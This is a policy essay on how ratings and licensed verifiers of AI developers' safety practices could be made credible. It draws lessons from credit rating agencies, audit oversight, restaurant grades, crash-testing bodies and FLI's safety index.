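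The bill's standard also leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model brings benefits of $100 billion a year, and the feared catastrophe would cost as much as COVID-19 did in the United States, which Weil puts at $16 trillion. If the verifier thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is

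$16 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $16 billion,

and the model passes easily. At 1 in 100 the expected loss is $160 billion and the model fails. Nobody has the data to say which estimate is right, so two honest IVOs could disagree, and the developer would naturally prefer the more optimistic one. This is how ratings shopping worked with complicated mortgage deals.

Supporters can reply that an IVO, unlike the mortgage raters, would face a regulator able to put it out of business. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the IVO had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. That is a serious threat, but it might push verifiers towards the defensive habits that credit rating agencies may have picked up after Dodd-Frank. An IVO that listed every conceivable weakness would be safer from revocation,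 but readers would struggle to find the warnings that matter.

It is also doubtful that a government would use its power to revoke a licence. Ball concedes that revocation would be "a really expensive thing for a state to do" and takes this as a reason for verifiers to fear it, but it is equally a reason for the state to hesitate. If a few IVOs served every major developer, and the law required each developer to have one, officials would be in much the same position as the SEC during the freeze of July 2010.

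Weil also argues that a government able to catch lax verifiers would need almost as much expertise as one that assessed AI itself, so it would gain little by outsourcing. This overstates the expertise needed. Comparing two reports on the same company, or asking a second IVO to repeat the first one's tests, takes less skill than inventing the tests, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials order reassessments for this purpose. They would still need some staff who understood the results.

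The immunity clause makes the incentives worse. As worded, it protects a verifier from suits by victims of a catastrophe it failed to warn about, but it doesn't protect a strict verifier whose angry client sues it for defamation or breach of contract. Some protection may be needed, because IVOs might refuse to work without it, as the credit rating agencies did. A fairer clause would also cover suits by developers over honest findings.

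### An auditor of auditors

Company accounting had a similar problem because listed companies hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts. After Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Companies still choose their auditors, but the board, a nonprofit corporation, inspects audit firms' work, sets standards that the SEC must approve, and can fine firms or bar them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so no audit firm can cut its funding.

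Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and update its methods as quickly as a private organisation, but the government would have final approval of its standards. Ball, Weil and Bri Treece of Fathom are co-authors of the paper, although this does not mean that each of them endorses every recommendation. People may find it easier to agree that somebody should inspect the verifiers than to agree on who should pay them.

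No law has yet created a separate board to oversee IVOs. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license and oversee them, advised by expert panels, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the AI industry. A separate board would probably be harder to pressure than an under secretary, who answers to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also wants American AI companies to succeed. But a board would still be exposed to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, although the provision did not survive the Senate.

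An inspector would also need enough reports to recognise leniency. If six developers each produced the minimum of two IVO reports a year, there would be only twelve to examine. An inspector could find sloppy work among them, but twelve would be too few to show statistically that one IVO is more lenient than another.

### What would happen to unofficial scorecards

FLI and SaferAI would not need a licence to keep publishing under the laws passed so far. California's register bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law, and SB 53 makes safety frameworks a legal requirement, but SB 813 defines an AI auditor as somebody who does this work on behalf of a third party. That definition does not cover a rater that reads public documents and publishes its own opinion. A rater hired by a pension fund to check whether a developer complied with SB 53 would come much closer to meeting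 it.

Unofficial raters are more likely to lose attention than the right to publish. A company with a poor grade from FLI could answer that a government-licensed verifier had found its precautions acceptable, and many journalists would consider the verifier's finding better evidence. The company might also stop filling in FLI's survey, arguing that it already tells its IVO everything. Credit rating agencies with official status kept their customers for decades almost regardless of the quality of their ratings, and licensed verifiers could get the same advantage, especially if the law required developers to use them.

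Licensed verifiers would replace only part of the raters' work. Each IVO would judge one developer at a time by its own methods, so readers could not use its reports to tell which company is more careful. FLI grades Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are probably too small for the FRONTIER Act's IVO requirement. Raters can also argue that the legal standard is too low, whereas an IVO has to apply it.

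Unofficial raters could also become a useful check on the licensed ones, as credit rating agencies paid by investors seem to have been on agencies paid by issuers. Published IVO reports would give them much better evidence than they have now. A rater could record which weaknesses each IVO found, whether the developer fixed them, and whether a developer changed IVO soon after a critical report, which would be the clearest sign of shopping for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' quality, and a scorecard of verifiers could be one such assessment.

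How well this works depends on how much of each report the developer publishes. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets and details of their safeguards, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction, and officials could ask for a review. The bill exempts these reports from freedom of information requests, so journalists could not get the full version that way.

Some raters might apply for a licence. SaferAI has the right kind of expertise, but as an IVO it would depend on developers for access, as METR does, and might stop ranking them. If the best raters all became IVOs, nobody outside the IVOs would have the skill to notice when one was too lenient.

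## Whether ratings change what companies do

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier's finding could lead officials to suspend a model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI have no such power and can influence developers only through the people who read their grades. FLI says it wants its index to create "reputational pressure" on companies.

For that pressure to make AI safer, a company's managers first have to notice their grade and care about it. They are most likely to care if someone they depend on uses it, such as a customer, an investor, a legislator or an engineer with several job offers. The company then has to change how it tests, guards or releases its models, not just how it describes them. Grades might also lead companies to copy one another. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sat on FLI's first panel, said such an index could draw attention to good practices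 and encourage competitors to adopt them.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants

The best-known evidence that a public grade can change conduct comes from restaurants. Los Angeles County had inspected their kitchens for years without showing customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card for its window. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card at once, while others waited months to require it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, uses those differences in timing to estimate the cards' effect, drawing on the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California.

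Hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards an A brought a restaurant 5 per cent more revenue than a B. The county's roughly 20,000 restaurants took in about $7.9 billion a year, so 5 per cent was worth around $20,000 a year to the average restaurant.

Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie's main evidence against leniency was a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that officials and commentators cited this figure in 61 per cent of the debates they identified over similar schemes.

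Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to more than 25 and found that the 20 per cent figure did not hold up. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before Los Angeles introduced the cards, and illness there was already falling from a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

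In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They reported a pronounced fall compared with central and northern California, but an insignificant one compared with the rest of southern California. The southern counties are the better comparison because they had the same outbreak, unless the Los Angeles cards also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. The 20 per cent figure is therefore too doubtful to rely on.

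Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. Customers seem to have responded to the cards, but without the hospital data it is hard to know how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens.

Restaurants are also an unusually easy case, because customers could see the card in the window while choosing and usually had another restaurant nearby. Chatbot users aren't shown FLI's grade when they open the product. Ho and colleagues mention weaker results outside restaurants, including a study of nursing home report cards that found only a minimal effect on which homes patients chose.

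### Polluters, surgeons and a university

Environmental ratings are a closer comparison, because investors use them and most customers never see them. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American companies that the ratings firm KLD had assessed. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The effect was stronger where improvement was cheaper or where the company expected to gain more. The study measured performance by toxic emissions, which companies must report to the government, so the measure did not depend on KLD's opinion. No comparable figure exists for the safety of an AI developer.

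Ratings can also make conduct worse. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. The states adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons can notice risks that the adjustment misses and improve their published records by turning the riskiest patients away. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients after the reports appeared, while sicker patients did worse. In Ho and colleagues' summary, this selection of patients made the report cards harmful on balance. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping its riskiest model for internal use, where Gray Swan and FAR.AI cannot test it.

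Leslie also saw limits to the restaurant result. He warned that health insurers with a public grade might change their behaviour to meet the criteria, even where the criteria were a poor fit for them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

An inflated figure for small classes helped Columbia University's ranking without any change that students would notice. In 2021 U.S. News & World Report ranked Columbia joint second among American universities, partly on the university's own figures, including a claim that 82.5 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, counted the classes in its online directory and estimated the share at between 63 and 67 per cent. Columbia later admitted mistakes and revised the figure to 57 per cent, and in September 2022 it fell to 18th in the ranking. It blamed outdated and incorrect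 methods, so the inflation may not have been deliberate.

Thaddeus could check Columbia's claim because the class directory was public, but outsiders have no such record for checking what a developer tells FLI about how it monitors the models it uses internally.

### The Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the clearest case of an AI rating changing what developers did. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

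For the first edition, the researchers scored ten companies on what was already public. For the second, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Wan and colleagues say that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and that some set up internal processes to produce the reports. Several revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their main models. The scores of all eight companies in both editions rose, by 50 points for AI21 Labs and one for OpenAI.

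The change was in what companies disclosed, and some of the new disclosures were minor. Several companies earned points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data. Wan and colleagues admit that the early editions also rewarded statements of little use, such as saying that a language model is capable of "text generation".

The average score fell 17 points in 2025 because companies became more secretive, the index added four low-scoring companies, and the researchers made the test harder. The four newcomers scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies in both editions fell only 6 points, from an average of 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones, so even the 6-point fall may be a poor measure of how much companies' conduct changed.

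But some companies began disclosing less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM, 74 per cent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. Whatever pressure the first edition created seems to have weakened within two years.

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all ranked in the middle. The researchers think large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments probably ask more questions about a model than individual users do.

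Averages can also hide gains and losses on individual criteria. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared what developers disclosed about training from one model release to the next. Across 24 comparisons, models gained credit on a criterion 28 times and lost it 38 times. The second and third versions of the open model OLMo both scored 17 out of 24, but the third lost credit for three disclosures and gained it for three others. A lost point means only that the newer documents did not meet the criterion, so the developer's practice may not have changed.

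The index may have had more influence on legislators than on companies. Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 edition contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress, although they are describing the influence of their own work. A law can apply even to companies that ignore the index.

### FLI's scores since 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) graded six companies, and all six have appeared in every edition since.

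| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
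| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The average rose by 0.38 over the whole period, and 0.32 of that came between the first two editions. In that interval, FLI cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, and two of the seven reviewers, including Bengio, left. Eleven people have served on the panel, and only four of them (Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell) graded all four editions. FLI could use its confidential records to work out how those four alone would have scored the companies, which would remove the doubt caused by changes in the panel.

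Between its July and December 2025 editions, FLI also moved lobbying on AI safety laws from its governance domain to information sharing. FLI describes Anthropic as relatively supportive of regulation, so the move may have contributed to the fall in Anthropic's governance grade from A- to B-. OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C- over the same months. In FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributes the general fall in that domain largely to "recent horrific incidents" involving ChatGPT. But FLI had also dropped two tests of how well models resist attack and added new benchmarks.

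The domain grades of the three leading companies, from the first edition to the latest, are more informative than the totals.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ to C+ | C to C+ | C to C+ |
| Current harms | B- to B- | D+ to C | C+ to C |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to B- | D- to C+ | D- to C |
| Existential safety | D+ to D+ | D- to D+ | D to D |
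| Governance | C+ to B | D+ to C | D+ to C- |
| Information sharing | D+ to B+ | D- to B- | D to B- |

All three companies improved most in information sharing, followed by safety frameworks. Anthropic's grades for risk assessment, current harms and existential safety are the same as in 2024. This pattern is consistent with companies finding it easier to publish information than to change how they work, although what the domains cover also changed.

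It is also hard to credit the index with the better frameworks. FLI itself says that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Many had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, before FLI published the first edition of the index.

### The weakened pause commitments

In July 2026 FLI reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. These four companies also have the highest grades, and all answered FLI's latest survey.

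The change hardly affected their scores. Between December 2025 and July 2026, none of the top three lost more than 0.07, and Meta gained 0.22. For safety frameworks, where a broken promise should count most, Google DeepMind fell from C+ to C, OpenAI stayed at C+, and Anthropic and Meta rose. Some companies may have made the change before December, but Anthropic made it in February 2026. A company considering abandoning its pledge had little reason to expect the index to damage its reputation.

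Nobody can test whether the companies would have retreated further or faster without ratings. But a promise to stop while competitors continue is among the most commercially damaging a developer can make, and a slightly better letter grade is a small reward for keeping it.

### Which advice the companies took

FLI tells each company how to raise its grade, so its later editions show which advice the companies followed.

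| FLI's advice | Later result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind: publish a whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | By December 2025 both had shared details, and Anthropic had promised a public version |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek: publish a safety framework (July 2025) | Neither had published one by July 2026 |
| Every company: publish a concrete plan for controlling AI at or beyond human level (July 2025) | In July 2026 six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety |
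| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud: answer the survey (December 2025) | Meta did; DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not |

Companies mostly followed only the advice that was easy to carry out, much as the companies Chatterji and Toffel studied responded more where improvement cost less. The exceptions were Chinese companies that did not take even fairly easy advice. FLI concedes that its method is rather Western-centric and that Chinese companies, which already work under state rules, have less reason to regulate themselves.

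The timing is consistent with FLI's advice having had some effect, but doesn't prove it. FLI's list of improvements includes no statement from a company that the index was the reason. OpenAI was the first of the rated companies to publish its full whistleblowing policy, but it did so after journalists had reported on its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, not after a bad grade. In December 2025 FLI also advised OpenAI to lobby less against state safety laws, and in 2026 OpenAI supported California's two laws on AI auditing, though it had plenty of other reasons to do so.

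Raters have an interest in saying that they matter. Max Tegmark told Axios that FLI's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but no company confirms this in the article. In December 2025, Cumming announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time". Cumming may have meant that five had never answered at once, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI had answered it that summer.

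It would be much better evidence if a developer said it had changed a decision because of a grade, especially if the change had put it at a disadvantage. Grades would also have more influence if money depended on them. A prospectus could list a poor safety grade among the risks to shareholders, an insurer could charge more to cover a company with an F, or a government could refuse to buy from any developer below a C. Developers would then have a stronger reason to become safer, but also to report flattering figures, as Columbia did.

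## A design for ratings that are believed and that last

None of the AI raters is much more than three years old, and AI Lab Watch has already stopped. Consumer Reports has tested products since 1936, and American insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. Both rate companies much richer than they are. They avoid depending on those companies in different ways, and each way has drawbacks.

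### Raters that have lasted

Consumer Reports' shoppers buy everything it rates in ordinary shops, and it spends $33 million a year on testing, according to its *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*. Buying in shops prevents manufacturers from sending it specially prepared products, which would be the easiest way to cheat. It has restricted the use of its name in advertising since 1936, under a policy explained in its *Policies And Financials*. The Leapfrog Group gave up that protection by selling its logo to the hospitals it grades.

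Consumer Reports gets most of its money from readers. Its *Financials* shows income of $244.4 million in the year to May 2025, including $208.3 million from subscriptions and other sales and $32.5 million from contributions. It had 4.6 million members, so losing any one of them would barely affect its income. Its net assets of $331.4 million help it withstand long lawsuits such as the one with Bose, which lasted about 13 years.

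Depending on readers for income is expensive. Consumer Reports spent $56.2 million on promotion and marketing that year, much more than it spends on testing. Membership fell by about 5 per cent, and most paying members are over 55, according to What's New in Publishing's *Consumer Reports’ Membership Model Shields Revenue as Traffic Declines*. Consumer Reports also earns income from brand licensing and a small amount from affiliate links, which usually pay a commission when a reader buys something, according to the same article. Its claim that members and donors fund it entirely is therefore slightly overstated.

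Consumer Reports' members elect its directors, who normally serve for at most 12 years, and the board checks candidates for conflicts of interest before nominating them. The members' control is limited because, under *Our Bylaws* (2025), the board chooses the candidates and 100 members are enough for a valid meeting.

IIHS gets its money from the companies that pay for car crashes. According to IIHS's *Membership*, more than 100 insurers, which write 94 per cent of American private car liability premiums, share its budget in proportion to their premiums. Carmakers pay nothing. An insurer that covers drivers' liability also pays when a car injures a pedestrian, so it has an interest in protecting people who didn't choose the car. IIHS rates how well cars avoid pedestrians, which a rater paid only by car buyers might have neglected.

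The insurers also provide a record of what happened afterwards, which no AI rater has. An affiliate of IIHS collects claims data from companies with over 85 per cent of the American private car insurance market. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the data showed that cars with electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, had 15 to 17 per cent lower collision losses. IIHS could therefore find out if a highly rated feature made no difference to claims.

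In return, IIHS sees cars partly as insurers do. From 1992 to 2010 it tested how much damage cars suffered in low-speed crashes, which affects repair costs more than safety.

The backers of Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. This mix makes it hard for one interest to control the star ratings, though the backers presumably take longer to agree on a new test.

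Consumer Reports and IIHS have campaigned as well as issued ratings. Consumer Reports spent $12.2 million on advocacy and education in the year to May 2025, and IIHS spent decades pressing for airbags. Campaigning alone therefore doesn't discredit FLI's grades. But FLI gives companies credit for signing a statement it organised, whereas a carmaker's views on airbag laws don't affect its crash-test results.

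FAR.AI and Gray Swan can copy Consumer Reports fairly closely because they test models that are on sale. FLI and SaferAI rate companies' risk management, which they can't buy and test, so they have to copy how the older raters are funded more than how they test.

### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Who chooses the rater | What it protects | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Nobody; the rater chooses whom to rate | Freedom to grade companies that refuse to help | Donors often share one view of AI risk, and some own shares in developers |
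| Subscribers | Readers | Freedom from the rated companies | Too few people may pay, and free readers get less |
| Developers, through a levy paid into a pool | The pool's managers | Freedom from any one developer | Developers can cut a voluntary levy together, and politicians can cut a compulsory one |
| Developers, with a neutral board assigning the rater | The board | No shopping for a lenient rater | A rater sure of work has little reason to do it well |
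| Insurers, under compulsory liability cover | Insurers | A payer that loses money if the rating is wrong | Premiums barely reflect the largest catastrophes |

Subscriptions look like the least promising way to fund AI safety ratings. If 70 per cent of Consumer Reports' income comes from members, as its marketing chief says, each member pays about $37 a year. A rater that cost $3 million a year would need about 80,000 subscribers at that price. People pay Consumer Reports when they are about to spend a lot of money on a car or a washing machine, and few have a similar reason to look up a chatbot company's safety framework. Banks and pension funds might pay much more each, but the rater would then depend on a few clients who could threaten to leave, and some of them would own shares in the companies it rated.

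Coffee considers a rule requiring institutional bond investors to get their own ratings from an agency the issuer had not hired. He expects many to resist, and some to choose the cheapest agency, which might save money by copying the ratings that issuers had already paid for. Large buyers of AI could respond to a similar rule in the same way. A purchasing department that needed a safety rating only to satisfy the rule would have no reason to pay for a good one.

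The levy has a better chance. Koivula and Tlaie, who proposed the version based on developers' capital spending, would put an independent nonprofit in charge, partly because competitors who pool money can face problems under competition law. Assessors would move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. They cite as a precedent the German entrepreneurs who formed an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The comparison is a little generous, because a factory owner whose boiler exploded lost the factory, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Developers therefore have less reason to pay for strict inspectors unless a law makes them.

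### Why nobody carried out the Franken amendment

The most serious attempt to stop companies choosing their own rater came from two American senators, Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. Their amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill left the fee with the bank that was selling a structured product but took away the bank's choice of agency. It would have worked like this:

1. The SEC would create a board made up mainly of investors, such as managers of pension funds and university endowments.
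2. The board would choose the agency that gave each structured product its first rating. It could use a lottery or take the agencies in turn.
3. The bank would pay that agency, and the SEC would limit the fee so that nobody could overcharge or hide a bribe in it.
4. The bank could hire other agencies for further ratings, or sell the product with no rating.
5. As records built up, the board would give more work to the agencies that had been accurate.

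The Senate passed the amendment in May 2010 by a large majority, with 11 Republican votes. The final version of Dodd-Frank replaced it with a study. Under the law, as reproduced in the U.S. Code (2010), the SEC then "shall implement" the Senate's system unless it decides an alternative would serve investors better.

The SEC finished the study in December 2012, about five months after the two-year deadline Congress had set. The study set out the advantages and drawbacks of each option without choosing one. Its key recommendation, according to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, was to hold a roundtable, which the SEC did in May 2013. S&P's representative warned that assigning agencies could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital, while an executive from a smaller agency, which stood to gain business, supported having agencies take turns.

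In a Senate speech that July, Franken quoted a satirical headline predicting that the SEC would keep talking about rating agencies until everyone stopped paying attention. The prediction was roughly right. Better Markets, a campaign group, complained in a 2022 letter to the SEC, *Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*, that no real progress had followed the study and the roundtable.

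Better Markets reads the law as an unequivocal order for the SEC to act, while Coffee wrote in 2011 that it authorised the SEC to do so. The wording is closer to an order, but it let the SEC consider alternatives and set no deadline for finishing. The large agencies, which issued about 91 per cent of structured finance ratings in 2011, had strong reason to welcome delay.

The plan also had weaknesses. The SEC pointed out in its study that banks could still shop for a second, friendlier rating, and that some agencies might refuse to take part. Coffee worried that a board could hand out work as political patronage. A lottery would prevent that, but he thought agencies with guaranteed work might behave like tenured academics, "placidly enjoying the quiet life". Rewarding accuracy would be better, but establishing an agency's record might take a decade or more, and new agencies would have none.

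Some of these problems would be smaller when rating AI developers. Coffee expected the number of bond deals to push the board towards assigning raters by lottery, but a board that assigned assessors to six or seven developers could consider each case. Catastrophes are too rare to show which assessors are accurate, though, so the board would have to judge the quality of their work directly.

Having a board assign raters would help only where a developer has to hire a rater, as under the proposals for licensed verifiers. No developer hires FLI or SaferAI, so there is no hiring decision for a board to take over.

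### Whether insurers can price a catastrophe

Assignment and pooling stop a developer from rewarding leniency, but they don't penalize the rater for its mistakes. Coffee reviews a proposal to pay credit agencies in the bonds they rate, so that an agency would lose money on an inflated AAA. He rejects it because the agency could sell the bonds before anyone discovered the mistake, or else would be stuck with thousands of tiny holdings. Paying an AI rater in a developer's shares would be worse, since the rater would profit from good publicity for the developer.

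Weil's proposal gets closer to the same goal by requiring each developer to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would assess the developers themselves or hire independent specialists to do it. Insurers could also require fixes as a condition of cover and reassess after a major change, such as a new training run or an open release. Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment.

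Insurers would have no long record of losses, but Weil notes that they covered satellite launches before any such record existed. They could base premiums on what they can observe, including the computing power used in training, test results and how widely a model is used. Secretive developers would pay more because they would be harder to assess. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018.

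Catastrophes are different because an insurer cannot lose more than the policy limit. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of cover faces an ordinary risk, such as a serious security failure, and a catastrophic one as costly as COVID-19 was to the United States. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Ordinary failure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Total harm | $500 million | $16 trillion |
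| Average harm a year | $50 million | $16 billion |
| Average cost to the insurer a year | $50 million | $10 million |

The insurer pays for all the ordinary failure but only 1/1,600 of the catastrophe. If the developer halved its chance of causing a catastrophe, society would gain $8 billion a year on average, but the insurer's expected costs would fall by only $5 million. The resulting fall in the premium might not cover the salaries of the people who made the improvement.

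Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the extreme risks and suggests several additions. All developers could share the bill for a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. The government could share extreme losses, as it does for terrorism. The law limits total terrorism payouts to $100 billion a year, which is well under 1 per cent of $16 trillion, though Congress could raise the limit. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss.

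His best reply is that better security, stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both insurable and catastrophic losses. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, which exposed weak safeguards and containment. This argument is persuasive for theft and misuse, but less so for the plans FLI grades under existential safety. Insurers are unlikely to receive a claim this year because a developer had no plan for controlling superhuman AI.

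Insurers therefore seem well suited to fund ratings of everyday AI harm, but not of catastrophic risk. If enough of them began covering AI, they could fund a rater as they fund IIHS, each paying in proportion to its premiums. Their pooled claims data might be more useful than their money, because raters could finally check whether developers with better grades caused fewer losses.

### A rater's money and conflicts

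For now, a public scorecard that covers catastrophic risk probably has to rely on donors. It should take no money from developers, even through a pooled fund. A pooled fund suits the assessors who work inside companies, and funding the two separately would leave the scorecard free to criticise the assessors.

No source should provide more than 10 per cent of the scorecard's annual cost, the same limit that American credit agencies have for a single client. The limit should cover only money that a donor could still withhold, so an unconditional gift already received, like the one behind FLI's endowment, would not count towards it. The rater should treat two foundations that depend on the same fortune as one source. A donor with a large stake in a rated company should face a lower limit, perhaps 5 per cent, and the rater should publish the stake beside that company's grade.

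A new rater would struggle to find ten donors at once. IIHS phases in its fees for new members, who pay 20 per cent of the full fee in the first year, rising to 100 per cent in the fifth. A rater could phase in its limit on each donor's share of funding in the same way, from 50 per cent in its first year to 10 per cent in its fifth, and publish the schedule.

A public register would list any jobs, fees, shares (apart from broad index funds) or legal disputes that connect donors, directors, staff and reviewers to rated companies. It would also list their public campaigning about AI. Reviewers with financial ties to a company could not grade it. Opinions would not disqualify them, since almost everyone who knows the subject has some.

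If a rated company has subpoenaed a reviewer's organisation, as OpenAI had when Sneha Revanur graded it, the reviewer falls between those two cases. The rater should keep the reviewer and publish the company's score with and without that reviewer's grades. Readers could then see whether the conflict affected the score, and companies could not remove critics by subpoenaing them.

The rater could adopt the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors, and bar reviewers from grading a former employer for two years. It is harder to stop reviewers from taking jobs at developers, especially in California, where courts rarely enforce noncompete agreements. When a reviewer leaves for a developer, the rater could have another reviewer redo that person's recent grades for the developer and publish any differences.

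Clean money cannot make up for weak evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- who controls the auditor;
- whether the auditor and the audited AI system share components, such as the same underlying model, that could fail together;
- whether anyone could have altered the evidence undetected.

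The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The method is for audits of AI agents, but it can also help correct scorecards. An auditor gets a 3 for control only if someone other than the audited party appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. FLI has outside funding but no such rights. Companies report on themselves in its survey, and those answers would get 0 for evidence, which would make the overall grade 0. A scorecard should therefore state what kind of evidence supports each score and, where that evidence comes from an audit, the assurance level.

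The second item in their list will matter more as raters start using AI to read thousands of pages. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research showing that models prefer their own outputs, so a rater should not use Claude to score Anthropic or GPT to score OpenAI.

### How the rater would score

The rater should fix the weight of every indicator before it collects evidence, and publish the weights. It should lead with numerical scores, and report what companies disclose separately from what they do. No indicator should reward a company for supporting the rater's own campaigns. Published weights also help the rater in court, because they show readers that the score rests on a judgement of what matters, which is partly why Avvo won its case.

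Each reviewer's scores should appear under a code, such as Reviewer 3, that stays the same from one edition to the next. Readers could then see whether a C means general agreement or a split between A and F, and whether a grade changed because of the company or because of a new panel. The rater should warn reviewers before they agree to serve that some people would guess who they were.

Published scores would also show how much the panel's size is worth. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling for the number of independent opinions that a group provides. If there are n reviewers and their errors have a correlation of r, the number is

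n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Seven reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.75 independent reviewers. At that correlation, even a thousand would be worth only two. If a more varied panel reduced the correlation to 0.2, seven reviewers would be worth 3.2. FLI would therefore gain more from replacing a few reviewers with well-informed sceptics of catastrophic risk than from doubling its panel. Nobody knows the true correlation for FLI's panel, partly because the individual grades are secret.

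Two weeks before publication, the rater should send each company the evidence about itself, without the scores. A company that saw its score would negotiate over it, as bond issuers could with credit rating agencies. Each company could correct factual errors and submit a short reply, and the rater would publish a list of the corrections it accepted.

A rater also has to make its tests harder from time to time. When IIHS began its crash ratings in 1995, about half the vehicles did badly, but virtually all have earned the top rating in that first test since the 2013 model year. IIHS therefore added tougher tests. One simulated a crash at the driver's front corner, and carmakers improved that side for several years until IIHS added a passenger-side test. Companies seem to improve what a rater measures, so if the list of indicators never changes, it gradually stops showing differences between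 them.

To keep scores comparable, the rater should announce each change to its method six months ahead and explain the reason. It should also rescore the previous edition with the new method and publish both results. A rescored December 2025 edition of FLI's index would have shown how much of OpenAI's later fall came from the two new indicators.

### Lawyers and a successor

The scorecard should buy legal insurance before it publishes its first grade, since every insurer turned the Midas Project down once it had a dispute. It should also keep a legal reserve, perhaps $1 million, that its directors cannot spend on anything else, and have a lawyer on call who knows how to object to a subpoena and get a suit dismissed early.

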